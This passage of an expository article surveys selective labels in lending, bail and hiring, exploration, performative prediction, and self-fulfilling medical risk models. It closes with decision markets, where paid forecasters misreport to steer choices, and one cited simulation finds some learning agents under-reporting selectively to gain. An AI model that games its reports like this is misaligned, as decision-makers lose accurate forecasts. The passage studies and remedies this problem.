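The direction of each bias is certain only if the other two steps do not depend on the results. When all three steps do, the overall bias can be upward or downward. For the widely used procedure lil'UCB, which keeps sampling until one option has received far more trials than the rest, Shin and colleagues prove that the reported winner's average is always biased upward. They call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners because the paper's theorem applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance.

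For an option fixed in advance, they also give an exact formula:

bias = −(covariance of the option's average and its number of trials) / (average number of trials)

In the opening example with four further trials, learners with a good start try the option five times and the others try it once. The covariance between the number of trials and the estimate is 1.2 and the average number of trials is 3, so the bias is −0.4. This matches the average estimate of −0.2 for an option worth 0.2. If an analyst pools the trials of many such learners instead of averaging their estimates, the bias disappears, because a learner with five trials then counts five times as much as a learner with one.

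The bias can be large in small experiments. Nie and colleagues simulated two options worth 1 and 0.75, with noise of standard deviation 1. After eight observations, estimates were 0.25 to 0.29 too low, depending on the rule used to choose between the options. With a rule that always picked the option with the higher average so far, estimates were still 0.20 too low after 1,000 observations, because that rule may never return to an option after a bad start.

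Sample splitting, with two observations at each step, also removes this bias, but in simulations with 8 to 40 observations it raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35%. A second method, which calculates how likely the rule was to produce the choices that were made, removed more than 80% of the bias and also lowered the mean squared error. It requires knowing the rule exactly and adding some randomness to the choices, so it cannot correct the bias in most existing data.

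### Selective labels in lending, bail and medicine

In the examples so far, the learner has tried every option at least once. But a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case.

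Recalibrating a model only on the outcomes of chosen options can make its predictions worse. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of repaying. Loan officers interview them and turn down those who make a bad impression, which is not an input to the model.

| | Accepted | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Number who would repay | 54 | 22 | 76 |
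| Repayment rate | 90% | 55% | 76% |

The bank sees only the first column, so recalibration raises the estimate from 80% to 90%. The new estimate is right for the applicants its officers accept, and a test on held-out records of accepted loans would confirm it. The bank then decides to save on interviews by accepting everyone whose corrected estimate is at least 85%. The new rule accepts all 100 applicants, and 76% of them repay. If a repaid loan earns 20 and a default costs 100, the bank expects an average profit of 8 per loan but makes an average loss of 8.8.

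The size of the error depends on why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two cases. If the bank based its past decisions only on information that the model also has, accepted and rejected applicants with identical records would repay at the same rate. But the bank may have accepted nobody with certain kinds of record, so the model must extrapolate to them. If the decisions also depended on something the model lacks, such as the officers' impressions, accepted and rejected applicants would repay at different rates even when their records are identical. A bank usually cannot tell from its data which case it is in.

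Banks have long used reject inference to estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues tested such methods on unusual data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so the outcomes of those loans represented all applicants. Reject inference brought only modest improvements, and tests on ordinary accepted loans were misleading about which methods worked. Estimating a model's performance over accepted and rejected applicants together was more useful. Using these estimates to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

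*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default, a rate of 4.2%. Without assumptions about the 5,780 rejected applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 1.7% to 61%. An earlier analysis used a statistical correction to narrow this range, but the new paper concludes that the data do not determine what the correction requires.

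*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds similar limits when it considers whether an algorithm could improve on judges who see more than the case file. In general, the data only narrow the answer to a range. A precise answer requires assuming that judges used nothing outside the file and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

Retraining can add to the problem. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model multiplies one characteristic of each person by a number θ and accepts people whose score is zero or higher. Everyone it accepts has the same value of this characteristic and a good outcome. A higher θ always fits these cases better, so retraining pushes θ to the highest value allowed. The data contain no outcomes for rejected people, which might have kept θ lower.

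### Exploration and its cost

The direct remedy is to choose some options in order to learn from their outcomes, which researchers call exploration. The bank in the example could approve a random 100 of the applicants whom its officers would reject at this score. It would find a repayment rate of about 55%, with a standard error of 5 points. At that rate, each loan loses 34 on average, so the test would cost about 3,400. Accepting 1,000 such applicants because of the 90% estimate would cost ten times as much. If the officers had been wrong about these applicants, the test would have identified good customers whom the bank could not have found from its ordinary records.

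Random trials spread the effort evenly. Upper confidence bound rules instead favour options about which little is known, by choosing the highest value of

estimate + bonus for uncertainty

Adding a bonus is the reverse of the cautious rule, which subtracts a penalty for noise. Caution suits a single decision that someone must defend, while a bonus suits a long series in which later decisions can use what earlier ones revealed. If the bonus in the opening example is 2/√n after n trials of the unknown option, that option's score after one bad result is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so the learner tries it again. It takes at least seven bad results in a row to bring the score below 0, and fewer than 2% of learners ever give up on the option, compared with half without the bonus.

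The bonus does more harm when the unknown option is in fact worse. If the option were worth −0.2 on average and its results stayed close to that, the learner would try it about 100 times before giving up and would lose about 20 in total. A smaller bonus would limit this loss but lead more learners to abandon good options.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes spending a limited budget on revealing the outcomes that most reduce uncertainty about serious losses per unit of cost. In medicine and criminal justice, this may harm people who never agreed to the risk, and random treatment or release may be unacceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone can observe the outcome. When a patient's outcome is unobserved, it asks experts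 to judge what would have happened. These judgements are imperfect, but without them the evaluation would cover only patients with known outcomes.

### Exploring in a hiring process

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested exploration on past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared two algorithms for choosing whom to invite to a first interview. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, which favours applicants unlike those in the existing records. Each algorithm learned from whether the applicants it selected were hired, but only if the company had actually interviewed them.

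| | Company's recruiters | Highest prediction | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of selected applicants hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of selected applicants | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm had no diversity target. It selected more Black and Hispanic applicants because its predictions for them were less certain, as the company had interviewed few people from these groups. Even when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithms, the algorithms' selections included a higher share of Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters' did.

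The hiring rates are themselves subject to selective labels, since most of the selected applicants never had an interview. Li and colleagues therefore used three checks:

1. Among people the company did interview, those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to get the job than those with low scores. The recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to the outcome.
2. Inverse probability weighting, which gave the hiring rates in the table, extended the comparison to all applicants. It assumes that recruiters relied on nothing outside the recorded information. This is plausible here because they saw largely the same CVs as the algorithms and did not meet the applicants.
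3. The company assigned applicants at random to screeners, some stricter than others. If screeners could spot quality that the records missed, the people whom strict screeners let through should have done better. They did not. Among applicants whose interview depended on which screener they got, those with high scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be hired.

The evidence that both algorithms would have beaten the recruiters is therefore fairly strong, although the company never used either to make decisions. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five points below the other's, which is a disadvantage if the company cares only about that rate. Being hired also reflects the judgement of the company's interviewers. For the few people with later records, high scores from both algorithms went with better performance ratings and more promotions than high scores from a model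 that imitated the recruiters.

### A standard for agents with limited computing power

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns the two requirements, accurate estimates and continued testing, into a general standard for an agent that makes a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns the rewards the other options would have given. Decision calibration needs that information to guarantee against regret, but this standard uses tests instead.

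The first requirement is that the agent must not overestimate in the long run. For any margin above zero, however small,

average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far

must eventually stay below that margin. This alone is weak. An agent that always estimates 0 satisfies it whatever it chooses, and so does a learner who gives up on a good option and correctly expects little from the alternative.

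The second requirement concerns rival claims, which the paper calls hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the record of those tests,

sum over tests of (reward − promise)

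falls without limit. This requirement is also too weak alone, because an agent that always estimates 1 never faces a higher promise and need not test anything.

An example from the paper shows how the two work together. In each round, the agent can take a known payment or bet on a distant binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The digits are fixed, but the agent lacks the computing power to predict them, so for its purposes the bet is worth 0.5. If the known payment is 0.4, this is the opening example of the hot stove effect on a different scale. Suppose the agent has lost one bet and now always takes the 0.4:

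1. A hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. This exceeds the agent's estimate of 0.4, so the agent must test it again and again.
2. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record improves. The agent may not go on rejecting it and must raise its own estimate to at least 0.49.
3. Since the agent must not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.49 on average. It can do so only by betting at least 90% of the time.

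Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push this share towards 100%. More generally, if some option always guarantees a given reward and the agent can work this out with little enough computation, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet the standard by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it predicts, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward lose their wealth and can no longer win. Hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so a run of bad luck doesn't rule any of them out permanently.

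The allowance makes exploration possible and limits the total overestimation. In one version, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. After a million rounds, all hypotheses together have received about 24, so the agent's average overestimate is at most 0.000024 per round. But the thousandth hypothesis has received only about 0.000014, far too little to outbid one that promises 0.4. The guarantee holds in the limit and gives no useful bound on how soon the agent will discover a good option. It also covers only the reward in the current round, so it does not protect an agent from a test that does lasting damage.

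## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

When people act on a prediction, their action can change the outcome that was predicted. Selection alone does not change the options' true values, so a project worth 20 is worth 20 whether its estimate was 15 or 25. The problem also differs from the case of a bank, which never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A hospital may see every patient's outcome, but only under the treatment that the prediction led to. Held-out data from before the model was used cannot show the effect, because nobody was acting on its predictions then.

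*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative case of a self-fulfilling prediction. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The patient goes without it and dies, as do others like them, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

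The other model predicts that a patient with sepsis will probably have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the fall. This prediction is self-defeating, and the model appears to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its predictions and prevented what it predicted.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of case into one theory. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes once that model is in use. The map from θ to D(θ) covers changes in people's records as well as in their outcomes, since loan applicants may close credit lines to improve their scores. The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models,

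distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that data points must move to turn one into the other.

A loss function, such as the squared error, measures how bad a prediction is. There are then two targets to aim for:

- A stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
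- An optimal model has the lowest average loss after deployment, when each candidate model is judged on the data that it would produce.

An example based on one of theirs shows the difference. If the model predicts a 50% chance of an event for everyone, the event happens to 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction.

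| Model | Predictions for the two groups | True rates after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model is calibrated, but the optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, because exaggeration pushes the outcomes towards certainty. Outcomes that are more certain are easier to predict, so the prediction error falls. The event still happens to half of all the people, as it does under the other two models.

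Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data change little when the model changes and the loss doesn't change steeply with the data. Without these conditions the models can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples where the only stable model has the highest loss after deployment of any model.

### Repeated retraining

Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining on the latest batch. Whether this settles down depends on ε and on two properties of the loss:

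- Its strong convexity γ is the least curvature it has as the parameters change. A high γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- Its smoothness β is the most that its slope can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. This is because retraining on data from two different deployed models produces new models that are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds of retraining shrink the distance to the stable model at least a thousandfold. If the loss lacks either property, or ε is too large, retraining may never converge.

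The simplest case has one number to predict, such as the change in a price. If an agency publishes a forecast θ, the change then averages a + bθ. A forecast rise brings in buyers and helps to cause the rise if b is positive, and brings in extra supply if b is negative. With squared error, γ and β are equal, and ε is |b| if the forecast shifts the price change without altering its spread. The theorem therefore requires b to be between −1 and 1.

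Direct calculation gives the same answer. Each retraining replaces θ with a + bθ, which leaves θ unchanged only at a/(1 − b). After t rounds,

θ − a/(1 − b) = bᵗ × (first forecast − a/(1 − b))

The table takes a = 12 and a first forecast of 12.

| b | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 24 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8 |
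| −1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| −1.5 | 12 | −6 | 21 | −19.5 | 41.3 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 30 | 57 | 97.5 | 158.3 | −24 |

In the last three rows a stable forecast exists, but retraining doesn't find it. When b is −1.5, the agency could reach it by moving only part of the way to the retrained forecast. Moving 40% of the way from 12 to −6 gives exactly 4.8. Smaller steps don't help when b is 1.5, because every step leads further from the stable forecast of −24.

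Retraining is also safer if the model's predictions don't affect some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected, the condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If half of all traders never saw the forecast, a b of −1.5 would act like −0.75 and the forecasts would settle. Outside events could still move the point they settle on.

Stable predictions are harder to find when outcomes don't respond smoothly to them. Many institutions act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome completely. Suppose a school supports pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and that a certain kind of pupil always graduates with support and never without it. If the model predicts 40%, these pupils get support and graduate, so the retrained model predicts 100%. The next year's pupils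 then get no support and drop out, the prediction falls to 0%, and the cycle repeats because no prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of a jump at the cutoff in Wisconsin's public schools, where pupils just below it were more likely to graduate than those just above it.

Even with smooth responses, a stable model can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem computer scientists treat as intractable. This holds even for squared losses and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. The one-number case avoids this difficulty because anyone who knows a and b can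 solve for the answer.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by choosing at random among several models. A learning method has no regret in the long run if no fixed model would have done better on the data that arose. They prove that an even mixture of all the models such a method has produced is stable, however the population responds. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, often has no regret in this sense. In the school example, it produces predictions close to 50%, some just above the cutoff and some just below. About half the pupils graduate, so no single prediction fits the record better than 50%. The mixture is therefore stable, but about half the pupils still drop out, even though all of them would graduate if everyone were supported.

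### Good calibration and bad decisions

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can negate themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a calibrated forecast can exist even when it influences the outcome. Perdomo shows how to find one. An algorithm that stays calibrated against an adversary who picks the outcomes, like the one by Noarov and colleagues, also stays calibrated when a population reacts to its forecasts. With n observations, the remaining error is of the order of 1/√n, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a jump in the reaction. The result applies when predictions influence outcomes but don't influence the records they are based on.

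Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. In an invented example, depositors empty a bank if a respected forecaster puts its chance of failure above 50%, and leave their money in if the forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is exactly 50%, the bank is equally likely to fail or survive.

| Forecast of failure | What happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
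| 0% | The bank survives | 0 |
| 50% | It fails half the time | 0.25 |
| 100% | It fails | 0 |

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The middle one has the largest error any forecast could have here. The forecast of 100% is never wrong, but it destroys a bank that would otherwise have survived.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, find the same trouble in medicine. In their main example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. It builds a model of six-month survival from tumour growth and keeps the treatment for patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats exactly the wrong patients.

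The figures in this table are invented, with equal numbers of patients in each group:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. It rises because the patients expected to do badly now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only AUC would think the model had improved.

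Monitoring calibration would at first reveal a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. The usual response is to recalibrate the model to predict 20%. That prediction is correct, but it again leads the hospital to withhold treatment, so every later check will confirm it. Recalibration would simply correct the error if the population were fixed, but here it makes the harm permanent.

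A model can also be calibrated both before and after deployment without any adjustment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting this happens only if the model changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect, so using the model did not affect outcomes. They assume one yes-or-no characteristic, a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients.

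The reverse error is to withdraw a model that works. Suppose that before doctors use a model, no patients receive a heart drug, and 40% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors then use the model to give the drug to the high-risk group, whose rate falls to 15%. If the groups are the same size, the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56, although using the model has prevented 25 heart attacks for every 100 high-risk patients. So a change in accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether a model helps or harms patients. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 in some settings, and models could cause harm even when treatment effects were not extreme.

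The radiotherapy model fails because it predicts survival under the old treatment policy, while the hospital needs to know how each treatment would affect survival. A model that predicted survival both with and without radiotherapy would show a benefit of 20 points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones. Decision calibration likewise requires correct predictions about the actions not taken. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such models but note that they require either data from randomised trials or the assumption that doctors' past choices depended only on what was in the records.

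The surest test is to randomly assign some doctors or hospitals to use the model and others to work without it, then compare how their patients fare. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the end. Observational records are a poor substitute if they don't show what people did with the predictions. As *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out, a doctor may override a recommendation, a planned treatment may never happen, and a treatment that matches the recommendation may be one the doctor would have chosen anyway. The same model with the same threshold can therefore help patients in one hospital but not in another.

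### Updating a risk score that doctors already use

Medical risk scores need updating as treatments and populations change. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, examine what happens if an analyst fits a new score to recent data and replaces the old one. In their hypothetical influenza example, high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, which makes influenza look rare. People using a score fitted to the new data might then conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

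The same can happen to a single risk factor. If a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors take patients off it. An analyst who then relates the original prescriptions to the later admissions will underestimate the drug's risk.

In their model each round has new patients, the analyst uses only the latest round's data, and a higher score always prompts more intervention. A higher score in one round therefore means a lower measured risk, and so a lower score, in the next. This is the price example with a negative b, except that a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 100%. Suppose a type of patient has a 60% risk of emergency admission without intervention:

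- If doctors intervene gradually, so that the risk becomes 60% minus half the score, successive scores are 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and they settle at 40%.
- If doctors treat everyone with a score above 30%, and treatment cuts the risk to 10%, the scores alternate between 60% and 10% for ever. In every second round the doctors withhold an effective treatment.

Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns occur under general conditions. When the scores converge, they "predict their own effect". The 40% is an accurate forecast for patients whose doctors react to that score, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment underestimates that risk by 20 points. Acting on the converged scores also doesn't generally make the best use of a fixed budget for interventions. Better statistical methods don't solve the problem and can make the observed performance worse, so a hospital might reject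 an improved score.

The cleanest remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Their outcomes show the risk without score-guided care. In the example with the 30% threshold, 100 such patients would give an estimate of the 60% risk with a standard error of about 5 points, but about 50 of them would have an emergency admission that treatment would have prevented. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

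An analyst can avoid a hold-out set by recording the interventions and modelling their effects, but this requires measuring each patient more often. Another option is to leave the score unchanged and adjust the interventions. Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score in use and applying each new score to the risk that remains. In a simplified model, this can bring everyone to about the same level of risk, though the scores become chaotic under some plausible responses to them. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that many of the models in use lacked an updating strategy.

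### Forecasters who want to influence the choice

The discussion so far has assumed that forecasts are honest. But a person or program with something to gain has a motive to misreport when its forecast influences the decision. The problem is clearest in decision markets, where a decision-maker asks experts what would happen under each option, chooses based on their forecasts, and pays them for accuracy.

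Payment usually follows a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. One such rule pays 1 − (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An expert who believes the probability of success is p, and reports p, expects to earn 1 − p(1 − p). But the decision-maker can score only the forecast for the chosen option, because nobody learns how the rejected options would have turned out.

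Suppose an expert believes that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance, and the decision-maker will choose whichever project has the higher forecast.

- If the expert reports both honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, and the expert expects to earn 0.76.
- If the expert reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the decision-maker chooses B, and the expert expects to earn 0.91.

The expert isn't penalised for lying about A because nobody scores that forecast. The expert gains by steering the decision towards the project whose outcome is easier to predict, which here is a near-certain failure. The forecast for the chosen project is perfectly calibrated, and the decision-maker isn't disappointed, but the regret is 50 percentage points. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that when the decision-maker always takes the highest forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee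 honesty. In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most agents learned to report accurately under a rule of this kind, but some learned to under-report selectively without being told to.

Yiling Chen and colleagues found the remedy, which is to choose at random. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection, however small, and divides the score for the chosen option by that chance. This is the arithmetic of inverse probability weighting. If option i has probability qᵢ and its forecast would earn an average score of sᵢ, the expected payment is

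sum over options of qᵢ × (sᵢ/qᵢ) = sum over options of sᵢ

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by influencing them and does best by forecasting honestly. Suppose the decision-maker takes the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The expert now earns 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average by reporting honestly, and 1.37 by lying about A. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) reports that Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is strictly best in such a market only if every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen.

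The decision-maker must sometimes carry out an option that everyone expects to be worse. In the example, this happens 5% of the time and lowers the average success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Reducing the chance to 1% cuts that loss to half a point, but raises the maximum payment for a correct forecast about the unlikely project from 20 to 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes this as the central drawback, since small probabilities make payments erratic and expose the decision-maker to large losses. The experts must also believe that the decision-maker will carry out a bad option if the draw selects it.

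Some designs need no lottery, such as the one in *Eliciting Social Knowledge*, where experts report simultaneously without seeing the reports their own will be judged against. No expert can be sure which option will be chosen, and under certain conditions this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the random draw. A decision-maker can also ask for less information. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that an expert whose report determines the decision can be paid to report truthfully how good the recommended option is, but not any further details of the forecast.

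These schemes all assume that the expert cares only about the payment. An engineer who will lead project A if it goes ahead has a reason to praise it under any scoring rule. Random selection weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, because a higher forecast still makes A more likely to go ahead.
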